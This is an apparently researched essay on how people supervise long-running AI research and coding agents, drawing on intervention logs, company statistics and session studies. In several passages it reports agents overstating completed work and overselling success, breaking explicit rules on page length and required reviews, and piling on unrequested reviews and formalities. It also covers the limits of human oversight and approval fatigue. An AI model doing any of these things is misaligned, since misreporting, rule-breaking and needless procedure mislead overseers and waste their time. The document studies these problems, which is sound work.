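At 10.5 hours, after 49 experiments, the researchers asked for "ground-breaking ideas from first principle". The agent spent the next 4.5 hours, nearly a fifth of the run, on other ways of reading a model's internal activity, all of which lowered performance. The researchers had used results from their main evaluation to choose the agent's starting point, so they had apparently finished it before the run. In that evaluation, sparse autoencoders, one of the methods the agent now tried, had given no reliable benefit. If the researchers had added a sentence telling the agent what had already failed, they might have saved some of the 4.5 hours.

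In the third nudge, the researchers encouraged the agent to try a method called backward lens, which it had considered and set aside. The test confirmed the agent's doubts. The researchers write in the main text that they gave no guidance about specific methods, which isn't quite right given this nudge, although the agent had thought of the method first.

Zhong and colleagues list nine breakthroughs and write that no human input directed the agent towards any of them. The list is generous, because the first entry is the starting version, which combined two methods the researchers had picked, and the last is a bug fix that didn't change the score. Direction is also hard to separate from help. The agent might have continued with small changes for hours without the first nudge, and it couldn't have added RelP without the permission.

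It is just as uncertain how much the second nudge delayed the agent. The breakthroughs before and after it were 6 hours and 45 minutes apart. But the next gap between breakthroughs, which had no nudge, was only five minutes shorter, so the agent might not have used those 4.5 hours any better on its own.

### Ten weeks of architecture research

The second record comes from Safdar and Saadeldin, whose agent designed neural networks for recognising images. Most networks of this type compare positions in an image, but these could compare only channels, the features the network computes, so the agent couldn't copy a standard design. The agent worked on three increasingly difficult image collections.

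The table leaves out the original brief, the move to the last image collection and the decision to stop. The figures come from the researchers' list of experiments, where an accepted change is one that beat the best result so far.

| Intervention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Told to end its turn after submitting a job | It kept checking the queue and sometimes took waiting jobs for running ones | A script woke it when the job had finished |
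| Literature access, permission to change code, a source required for each idea | 36% of changes accepted; 2 of 42 experiments changed code | 38% accepted; 16 of 21 changed code |
| Larger network and harder images; told to re-tune the training | Settings chosen for the small network | Two settings it had switched off now helped, adding 1.07 points |
| Plateau pointed out; told to put structure before settings | Five changes to settings, three accepted, two of them worth 0.01 points each | Twelve code changes in a row, two accepted, worth 0.19 points together |
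| Told to reread the whole research log each session and keep a summary | The log outgrew what the agent could use | More coherent proposals, in the researchers' judgment |
| "Bold structural hypothesis" required, with five example directions | 10 of 31 changes accepted | 2 of 17 accepted, worth 0.26 points together |

The researchers don't give an exact date for the nudge at the plateau, so I placed it where the agent abruptly stopped adjusting settings and began changing code.

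The agent followed this nudge for a dozen experiments but gained very little. Progress was already slowing, so more changes to settings might have gained even less. After the instruction to be bold, its first attempts at all five suggested directions failed, and one experiment that combined two of them lost 14.72 points. Both later gains came from one of the five, an approximation of the comparison between channels that needed less computation. Some of the other directions had been in the original brief, and the agent had ignored them for weeks, which probably made little difference, given the results.

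The instruction to re-tune the training has better support. The agent had carried its settings over to the larger network without checking them, and correcting two produced just over half of that phase's improvement. Anyone who trains neural networks could have given this advice without reading the log. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest automating it by recording where each finding was tested and rechecking the important findings whenever the network or data change.

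The effect of the memory rule is harder to judge. In the first phase, the agent tried the same distribution of layers in experiments 19 and 36, and both attempts failed. Other settings had changed in between, so the second attempt may have been reasonable rather than a lapse of memory. The researchers also briefly removed the fixed template for log entries to save text, and report that the agent's decisions got worse. They give no figures for either effect.

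### Oversight outside the intervention table

Safdar and Saadeldin describe their table as a complete record, but in an appendix they mention one to two hours a day of "passive oversight" while the agent was active, when someone watched for failures and got the agent moving again. If the agent was active every day of the ten weeks, this adds up to 70 to 140 hours, far more than it takes to write nine interventions.

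The appendix also describes repairs that aren't in the table. The agent twice tried to train a network on the cluster's login computer, so the researchers added a script to block this. Another script reduced the cluster's confusing status messages to "queued", "running" or "finished". Without daily oversight, the run could have stopped for days over a fault that takes minutes to fix. The table is therefore a good guide to the strategic decisions, but it understates the amount of human work.

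### Process repairs and research ideas

Other long runs show a similar division of work. In Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, agents spent several weeks studying how zinc and copper atoms arrange themselves on the surface of a catalyst. People intervened 16 times:

- nine approvals at decision points;
- three technical corrections;
- two changes to the goal;
- one rule about which results to exclude;
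- the original assignment.

The researchers turned the three corrections and the exclusion rule into reusable instructions, and none of those problems came back. Such instructions can help repeatedly, which is a big advantage over a research idea that helps at most once. Like Carlini's compiler tests, a repair built into a script doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went further and gave no research advice after the start. The agent received only fixed messages, such as one to resume after it had reached a usage limit, and reviews written by another AI. Much of the human guidance had moved into the starting instructions, which were about 7,300 words long and which Fujimura had revised over 13 earlier runs. All five runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of an academic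 workshop. So an agent given such detailed instructions can complete a small research project with only process support during the run.

People can also get the process wrong. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-day run in which agents predicted how cells respond when a gene is suppressed. An official grader accepted two entries a day. At first the researcher had to approve each entry, and the agents held candidates back until one looked clearly better. They received only one official result in a week and made no progress. The researcher later required the agents to use both entries every day. After that, new best scores came almost daily.

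The agents in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a study of chip-design software, added too much procedure on their own. In four of the 16 interventions that the researchers selected from one project, a person told the agents to cut back on reviews and similar formalities.

The most valuable intervention in Wang and colleagues' run came when the researcher noticed that one of the six measures averaged into the official score had been zero in every entry. The grader gave zero for any error above a fixed limit, so the agents couldn't tell whether they were getting closer. They began tracking the raw error instead, and the next improvement was the largest of the run, adding 0.0448 to a score that rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342 overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpreting official results helped more than proposing methods.

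An engineer did something similar in *MLE Agents* (2026), where agents improved a recommendation system. The score was rewarding the agents for trivially easy click predictions, so the engineer changed it. Such mistakes are easy to miss in a log of experiments because every experiment looks normal. A person who asks what the score measures can find these mistakes without being better than the agent at designing models.

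Wang and colleagues also found that they had to state a rule only once if they could write it down, but had to repeat judgments about where to spend effort, even after building a tool for them. In the check-in model from the first section, uptake is close to 1 for a rule such as "use both entries every day" and much lower for "don't spend so long on this". This may be another reason process advice looks so effective in these records.

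### When the agent follows bad advice

The second Pando nudge and the failed directions in the architecture run set the runs back because the agent did what people suggested. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* reports another case, in which one technical suggestion led to a useful program but a later one didn't improve quality. The paper concludes that "our advice was itself a hypothesis to investigate".

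Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, measured the effect of bad advice directly. For most of their tests, a model that knew the correct solution wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think you need to update" a certain file. The researchers added it to the task as the user's opinion, not as an order. These are the success rates on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified):

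| Model | Terminal-Bench | With a wrong suggestion | SWE-bench Verified | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 36.0% | 77.2% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 44.9% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4% | 53.9% | 79.8% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9% | 61.7% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 76.5% | 58.0% | 80.5% | 64.0% |

Comparisons between models are rough, because on Terminal-Bench the Gemini models wrote their own wrong suggestions while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them for the other two. But every model in the table did worse on both tests when given a wrong suggestion. The suggestion did no harm in one other case, when Gemini 3.7 Flash worked on a harder set of software repairs. Warning the agent in its instructions to watch for misguided requests helped only partly. The newest models may resist wrong suggestions better, and real supervisors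 don't choose their suggestions to mislead. The experiment shows how much damage a wrong suggestion can do, but it doesn't measure how often people make one.

The damage from bad advice also depends on what happens after the agent acts on it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an agent that followed a wrong suggestion to the end failed the task. In the Pando run, the agent tested each new version and discarded those that scored worse, so the bad nudge wasted time but didn't lower the final result. Good tests therefore protect a project from its supervisor's mistakes as well as the agent's. When such tests exist, a supervisor can limit the wasted time by setting a time limit on a speculative idea. A one-hour limit would have saved the Pando agent 3.5 hours.

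### What an unguided copy would add

In both main cases, the researchers judged their own influence. Zhong and colleagues decided which changes were breakthroughs and which inputs had led to them. Safdar and Saadeldin classified all their interventions as strategic, including the list of five example directions. Both teams were presenting research by an agent, so they had some reason to see their own role as small. An outsider who read the full logs might divide the credit differently.

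Neither team also continued its run without the interventions for comparison. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes an experiment with this comparison. An agent was improving a model's score on AIME 2025, and an expert read the results so far and gave the agent guidance. The guided continuation reached 26.67 per cent within 1.65 hours, while the original run stayed at 23.33 per cent until its 12-hour budget ran out. The difference is one more correct answer on a 30-question exam, and with only one run of each kind, it could easily be due to luck.

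Repeating the rest of the Pando run five times with the first nudge and five times without it would have shown whether "try more radical approaches" ended the plateau. If spending was even throughout the run, each copy would have cost about $500, for a total of about $5,000. The architecture run used about 2,400 hours of processor time, so repeating all of it would be much more expensive, but the researchers could have copied it at a single nudge and compared only the next dozen experiments with and without that nudge.

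## How often people step in during real work, and what they correct

Each log in the previous section covers one project, and the people who published it chose which one. AI companies can count interventions across whole research departments, though they publish very little about what people said when they intervened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has the most direct figure. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks worth four to eight hours of human work.

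### What the companies counted

OpenAI had an AI agent classify its researchers' coding sessions. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed, so a four-hour task is one that would take a person four hours, even if the agent finished it in ten minutes. OpenAI left out every task with an uncertain outcome. Its graph of success rates also omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so that a few people with unusual habits don't determine a result.

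The first exclusion probably matters more, because it is much harder to establish that an analysis reached the right conclusion than that a script ran or a bug disappeared. If the uncertain cases were mostly analyses, the figures leave out much of the work in which human judgment is most useful. OpenAI also didn't define an intervention in September, or publish how often its classifier agrees with a human reader.

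In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the report's main figures, which come from a revised method and count the tasks agents finished without intervention.

Two other companies have published similar figures. At Google DeepMind, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

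| Company and date | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | At least one intervention | Successful tasks of 4–8 human hours | Over half |
| OpenAI, November | Success without intervention | Delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| OpenAI, November | Success without intervention | Delegated tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
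| OpenAI, November | Success without intervention | Monitoring training runs, 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| OpenAI, November | Success without intervention | Writing inference and serving code, same period | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, October | A person had to steer or contribute | Code changes | About 88% |
| Anthropic, August | Claude did most of the task from a broad prompt, under supervision | Research and development work, by human working time | 26% |

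Inference and serving code is the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

OpenAI's September figure is a share of successful tasks, while its November figures are shares of all delegated tasks. Suppose that agents receive 100 tasks, finish 35 alone, finish another 40 with help and fail at 25. Then 35 per cent of all tasks succeed without intervention, and 40 of the 75 successes, or 53 per cent, involve an intervention. Both of OpenAI's results for four-to-eight-hour tasks could come from a set like this, although they cover different months and the method changed in between.

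In the same example, 65 per cent of the tasks don't count as unaided successes, but only 25 per cent are failures. Some news reports missed this distinction. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents fail 75 per cent of complex inference coding tasks, but that figure also includes any task that succeeded after a person helped.

OpenAI measured 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human labour. This figure counts all running time equally, whether or not the work produces anything useful. Fortune misread it, reporting that the agents produce more than three days of research output for every day OpenAI's researchers work.

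Google DeepMind's 88 per cent is compatible with the higher success rates at OpenAI. A single research task can involve many code changes, and one remark from a person might be enough for a change to count towards the 88 per cent. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code at the time, so people were mainly steering code that AI had written.

Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February, measures something different again, because Claude can lead a task while a person supervises it. The estimate also relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

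### Interventions that weren't necessary

None of these figures shows what would have happened if the person had not stepped in. Sometimes the agent has already solved the problem. In an Anthropic example described by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's approval counts as an intervention in this reference, even though it didn't correct anything.

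People also step in because they have changed their minds or prefer a different style. An impatient supervisor may point out a bug at minute five that the agent would have found at minute ten by running its tests. In all these cases the log contains an intervention followed by a success, just as it would if the agent had needed the help to succeed.

A task without interventions may have gone well, or people may not have checked it closely. A falling intervention rate could therefore mean that agents are improving or that people are paying less attention.

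OpenAI could separate these cases by copying a random sample of tasks at the moment someone intervened, letting the copies continue without human help, and counting how many succeeded. With 200 copies and a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Tasks that change shared systems would be hard to copy, but many coding tasks wouldn't.

### How delegation changes the rates

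OpenAI itself warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The large gap between task types shows how much this could matter. If a share *m* of the tasks consists of monitoring training runs and the rest of writing inference code, the expected rate of success without intervention is

25% + *m* × 54%.

The rate is 25 per cent with no monitoring and 46 per cent when monitoring makes up 39 per cent of the mix. A change in the mix could therefore produce almost all of the rise that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks, even if agents hadn't improved. This is only an illustration, because real researchers delegate many other kinds of work, and better models very likely explain some of the rise. But the mix did shift toward monitoring, which was one of the uses of agents that grew most noticeably at OpenAI between January and August, measured by the amount of text agents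 produced.

Delegation can also hide an agent's progress, because people may give it harder tasks as they come to trust it, which lowers its success rate again. And they may never delegate work they expect it to do badly. At OpenAI in August, high-level planning was still a very small fraction of agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. Researchers would probably have had to intervene more often if they had delegated more of those decisions.

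Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use Claude, suggests that trust grows slowly. New users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing the same research, reports that the share is over 40 per cent after 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may only be changing a setting they never liked.

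### Session logs from open-source developers

Public logs of coding sessions contain people's messages, so researchers can see what they objected to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share, from more than 700 public code repositories. The researchers compared several language models' labels with those of human experts, then used a model to label the messages.

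In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. In another 45.7 per cent, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, far less often than in Anthropic's own data.

These figures come mostly from short turns, so they don't mean that agents go wrong half the time in long runs. A turn covers everything the agent does in response to one message. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Most of these sessions are conversations, in which users can ask for a small change with almost no effort.

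Rates per turn also look very different from rates per task. If a user interrupts 4.5 per cent of turns, and each turn is independent of the others, the chance of at least one interruption in *n* turns is

1 − 0.955ⁿ.

Over ten turns, the chance of at least one intervention is 37 per cent. If pushback also counts as an intervention, the rate per turn is 50.2 per cent, and the chance reaches 88 per cent after three turns. A rate per task, like OpenAI's, therefore depends heavily on how many messages the person and the agent exchange.

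Baumann and colleagues also sorted the users into types. The most common were "expert nitpickers", who kept the same goal throughout and corrected the agent's work in detail. Users changed their goal midway in at most 8.0 per cent of sessions. Most of the pushback was therefore probably about the agent's work rather than a change of goal, although a nitpicker's complaint may be about taste.

Users committed (saved to the project's permanent history) 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote and deleted 29.8 per cent. Agents or users rewrote the rest. Some of the deleted code may have been useful as an experiment, so the deletions don't measure errors directly.

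Baumann and colleagues suggest that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive, because sessions in which both the person and the agent wrote code cost the least. These sessions had a median cost of $0.92 per 100 committed lines, compared with $2.71 when the agent wrote practically everything. But the committed lines include those the person wrote, so even sessions in which the agent contributed no code have a cost per 100 lines, $1.33. A person who writes half the code therefore lowers the agent's cost per line, whether or not their guidance improved its work.

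The developers in this dataset are early adopters who work in public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories. This larger collection covers more kinds of tools, but it still lacks the private company projects where agents run longest.

### Reviews of finished work

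Session logs record only the faults that users mentioned, but a reviewer who checks every piece of work against the same list can find others. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* describes an early review of this kind. METR gave an agent 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now long out of date.

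The agent couldn't see the developers' tests, and its code passed them 38 per cent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
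| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four changes, so the 25 per cent is a single change, which passed all the tests even though its main function was wrong. Apart from the main function, the changes that passed had about as many problems as those that failed, so passing the tests was little indication of whether the rest of the work was finished.

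METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the agent's change ready to merge, and 26 minutes if the change had passed the tests. A developer had needed 1.3 hours (78 minutes) for a whole task. The agent therefore saved a little under half the time on average, and about two thirds when its code passed the tests. These estimates are rough, and they did not come from the developers who wrote the original solutions.

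Most of these faults take very little knowledge to point out, as in METR's example comment, "you forgot to add documentation". But all 15 changes had at least three of the five problems, so a reviewer would have had to write several such comments for each. The agent had only one attempt and received no feedback, so the review can't show how well it would have responded to comments. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and a small private project might have accepted some of the changes.

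The problem outlasted that model. In METR's 2026 follow-up, described earlier, software maintainers would have rejected many solutions that passed the automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a gap between benchmarks and office work. It compared the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's benchmark of task lengths. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence against forecasts of rapid automation. But part of the gap may come from different definitions of success, since a task that an agent finishes after one correction is a success for the user but is not a success in OpenAI's unaided rate.

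For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six much newer models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. No model reached the level Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on the group's index of benchmark results. On one task, the analysis of a data centre, two Claude models did as well as a contractor would.

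In Epoch AI's results, models working on research tasks tended to recycle ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss which findings mattered most. A supervisor could respond to each of these problems with a short comment, such as a request for a second attempt. The results don't show how much such comments would improve the work.

### Six kinds of mistake

The mistakes people correct in these studies and in the projects described earlier fall roughly into six groups. The table gives one documented example of each.

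| Mistake | Example | How a person can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing sight of the goal | In some of the lowest-rated sessions that Baumann and colleagues inspected, the agent's work had nothing to do with the request | Compare the latest work with the original request |
| Stopping early | Greenblatt's agents reported large tasks as finished when parts were missing | Go through the instructions one by one |
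| Poor priorities | Agents designing chip software spent so much effort on reviews and formalities that a person repeatedly told them to cut back | Ask what the last day of work achieved |
| Departing from an agreed design | Zhong and colleagues' agent proposed new test inputs, though every method in the study had to use the same ones | Check the plan against the rules of the study |
| Flawed data or analysis | Mishra-Sharma's agent tested its cosmology program at only one set of parameter values | Ask which cases the check covers |
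| Code that passes its tests but can't be merged | The four changes in METR's review | Read the code with the project's standards in mind |

The six groups overlap. For example, an agent that leaves out the documentation has both stopped early and produced code that nobody can merge. The researchers who label sessions don't use these groups, so there are no counts to show which mistake is most common.

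The first two require hardly any expertise. Someone who knows the original request can notice that an agent is doing something else, which fits Greenblatt's remark about mistakes that are obvious to an outsider. Priorities are harder to judge because that requires knowing roughly what each piece of work is worth. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI interviewed its researchers, they criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

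A supervisor needs a design to compare the work with to notice departures from it, and many sessions don't have one in a convenient form. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares what coding agents planned, did and reported in an earlier release of SWE-chat. Agents had used a structured task list in only 1,211 of its 5,851 sessions, about a fifth. In the others, a supervisor would have to reconstruct the plan from the conversation. Asking the agent for a written plan at the start takes little effort and makes later departures easier to see.

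Flawed data and analysis are the most dangerous of the six in research because they can make a result look better, and a supervisor then has little reason to ask where it came from.

### What people miss

Some errors get past the people responsible even when the work is important to them. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Publication led to quick corrections, but an agent's result inside a company may never have as many readers.

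Supervisors of long runs have overlooked simpler things. In the virtual-cell project, the researcher, who was supervising several agents, at first missed the measure that was zero in every entry. Li and colleagues published the Graveyard Bench sample that doesn't match their own description. The information was visible in both cases, but noticing the problem required comparing two things that they had no particular reason to compare.

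Supervisors also have more and more to read. In October, the average researcher at OpenAI ran agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, which is 45.6 hours. More than two thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once at their daily peak. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reading the agents' work would have

(8 × 60) ÷ 45.6 ≈ 10.5 minutes

for each hour of agent activity. With two hours a day for reading, this falls to about 2.6 minutes. Greenblatt's fifteen minutes a day would give a single agent that runs around the clock even less, about 0.6 minutes per hour. That can be enough to notice that an agent has lost sight of its goal, but a person can't read much code or retrace an analysis in that time.

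Requests for approval don't solve this problem. Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93 per cent of the requests, according to Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the actions may have been fine. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. He prefers Anthropic's automatic alternative, though he notes it would have failed to stop the action in 11 per cent of cases.

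Approval requests also have supervisors judge one command at a time, but most of the mistakes in the table only become visible over many commands. When an agent runs an experiment on the wrong question, every step can be harmless, and a supervisor who has approved forty of them may still not know what the agent is trying to find out.

Baumann and colleagues' data on security suggest that people mostly correct what they can see. Users pushed back about equally often whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code. But an automatic scanner found that the committed code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all of it, compared with 0.15 when the agent and the user wrote it together and 0.12 when the user wrote all of it. A user can work with an insecure program for months without noticing the problem, while a missing button is obvious to anyone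 who opens the program.

This comparison has weaknesses. People who let an agent write everything may have less experience or less at stake, and the scanner can raise false alarms. The rate for all the code together was only 0.13, so the high rate for commits written almost entirely by agents must come from no more than a few per cent of the lines. Still, a scanner is inexpensive to run, and fatigue doesn't affect its checks.

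Agents' own reports can also mislead. Another team, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions. Greenblatt saw overselling much more often on large tasks. A second AI model could read everything, but it may miss the same problems the agent does. In Epoch AI's test, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Companies already notice the limit on human attention. At Anthropic, code review by people has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

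1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Suppose a change used to take four hours to write and one hour to review. If agents write it ten times faster, the total falls from 5 hours to 1.4, which is about 3.6 times faster, and review takes 71 per cent of the time. Even if writing were instant, the whole process would be only 5 times faster. To go faster than that, a team has to shorten the review, and a shorter review will usually catch fewer mistakes.

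The evidence doesn't show how quickly a person's judgment declines as the number of agents grows. An experiment could measure this by planting known mistakes of all six kinds in the work of one, four or eight agents and giving supervisors the same amount of time to find them. Supervisors watching eight agents would probably still notice one that had stopped early, but they would be much more likely to miss a flawed analysis, because finding one takes several uninterrupted minutes with a single agent's work.

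## Research agents that received criticism and kept to their course

Criticism does little good if the agent doesn't change direction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that received plenty of criticism and made limited use of it. Each had six days to answer the main question of an AI paper that wasn't yet public. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and rejected both submissions. The agents' own AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections.

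The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with $3,000 of model credits and a separate budget for graphics processors. They had these questions:

- The Personas agent had to find out whether a language model's habits of behaviour can be described as positions in a "trait space" and controlled by changing the model's weights.
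- The TabPFN agent worked on models that make predictions from tables of data. These get worse without warning when new data differ from their examples. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the model's internal workings and ignores harmless differences.

A sub-agent reviewed each draft, seeing only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and the agents could also use three outside AI review tools. People intervened three times, to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing, but they never told an agent to change its research.

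### The Personas run

The agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. It tried the first, got some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the other two. It had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behaviours it hadn't trained. When an early test showed no such effect, it dropped this claim and used its computing budget to confirm the negative result on more models.

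The first AI review gave the draft 3 out of 10 and listed ten weaknesses. The agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer wanted. It later compared its method with a competing method on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The next three reviews all gave 4 out of 10, a "weak reject", while the list of weaknesses grew to 20.

The agent responded to criticism, and its paper became more accurate. But the agent kept removing claims without finding anything interesting to replace them. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the original authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

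At the deadline, the agent submitted a paper that it rated below the standard for acceptance and listed what it would do with more time. The researchers gave it another day but no other help. Only after this extension did the agent make its boldest late attempt, a nine-hour experiment with a new method. The experiment clearly failed, and the agent stopped, having spent $1,130 of its $3,000 budget.

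### The TabPFN run

This agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never revised its plan after that, with more than 100 hours left. A critic sub-agent twice refused to approve its exploration, so the agent kept exploring into the second day. It then committed, 40 hours ahead of its own schedule, to the conclusion that the inner workings of these models give no advantage in detecting harmful changes.

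Kirgis and colleagues show that the next ten rounds of review all ended in a score of 4 out of 10, while the number of weaknesses fluctuated between 9 and 18. The agent did examine contrary evidence. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse its conclusion, it checked the statistics and found an error. But it didn't treat ten rejections as a reason to start again, and it submitted its final draft with 59 per cent of its model budget unspent.

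Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, one of the original authors, gave the paper 1 out of 6. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tested don't work, but he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no useful signal exists. The agent was therefore probably right to drop those approaches, but it shouldn't have generalized from their failure.

A mark that never changes also gives an agent little guidance, because it doesn't show whether the latest revision helped. Someone who knew nothing about tabular data could have looked at the ten marks together and seen that the revisions were making no progress.

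### What the AI reviewers had noticed

The experts' main objections overlap with those in each agent's last AI review:

| Run | Expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | The conclusion goes far beyond the experiments | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The agent rewrote a rival method whose code is public | The comparison "rests on author reimplementations" |
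| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | The measure of control may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Personas | The writing is dense and heavily hedged | One passage "argues with hypothetical reviewers" |

Some of these comments may have arrived too late to use. But Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents answered basic criticisms throughout the runs by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for stating its limitations but said it sometimes overstated them.

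The reviews also mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A person could have helped by picking the most important objection. The verdicts conflicted, too. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting both papers, and both agents cited this in their final reports. But the strongest tool listed 23 weaknesses in the Personas paper. The TabPFN agent never used that tool, although the researchers had paid for a review and told the agent to get one.

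Both agents broke another explicit rule by writing more than nine pages, and NeurIPS would have rejected their papers without review for this. The exploration rule is a less clear case. The researchers told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a sub-agent judged the exploration sufficient. The researchers count this rule among those the agents ignored, but a sub-agent approved the Personas agent's exploration at the first request. That agent abandoned its own 42-hour plan, but it may have stayed within the rule, which let one AI release another from the wait.

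### Too few ideas, or no second look?

The coauthors disagree about why the agents kept to their course. The main text attributes it to a lack of creative problem solving. Some coauthors see epistemic lock-in, in which an agent settles on a conclusion and can no longer make good use of evidence against it. Others see faulty reasoning. A supervisor's response would depend on the cause, since an agent without ideas needs a suggestion, which a locked-in agent might dismiss.

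The two agents may have kept to their course for different reasons. The Personas agent still had two untested methods in its own plan, so it wasn't short of things to try. The TabPFN agent had used up its six approaches and needed a new one. It also didn't run a rival method's public code. Doing so required neither creativity nor giving up its conclusion, so the omission looks more like poor judgment about which weaknesses mattered.

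Several observations could separate the two explanations:

| Observation | If the agent lacks ideas | If the agent is locked in |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh agent gets the question and data, but not the conclusions | It proposes much the same approaches | It proposes better ones |
| The stuck agent gets a promising idea from the original authors | It pursues the idea | It dismisses the idea or soon goes back to its old course |
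| Experts rate a list of alternatives that the stuck agent writes | Few are any good | Some are good, but the agent hasn't tried them |
| The agent records its confidence in its conclusion after each review | Confidence falls, but no new plan follows | Confidence stays high |

The agents could have tried the fresh start themselves by launching sub-agents that had no information about the failed approaches, but they rarely did. The OpenClaw bug accidentally came close to testing a fresh start when it forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run, and after each reset the scaffold pointed the agent back to its project files. The agent still kept to its course, so if it was locked in, it must have picked up the conclusion from those files each session.

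Agents do not usually record how confident they are in a hypothesis. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent without a special protocol went straight from evidence to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating what it now believed. The proposed protocol makes the agent give each hypothesis a probability before and after testing. These records can still be ambiguous, because a probability may stay high either because the hypothesis is correct or because the agent did not test it severely enough.

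### What happens when an agent forgets

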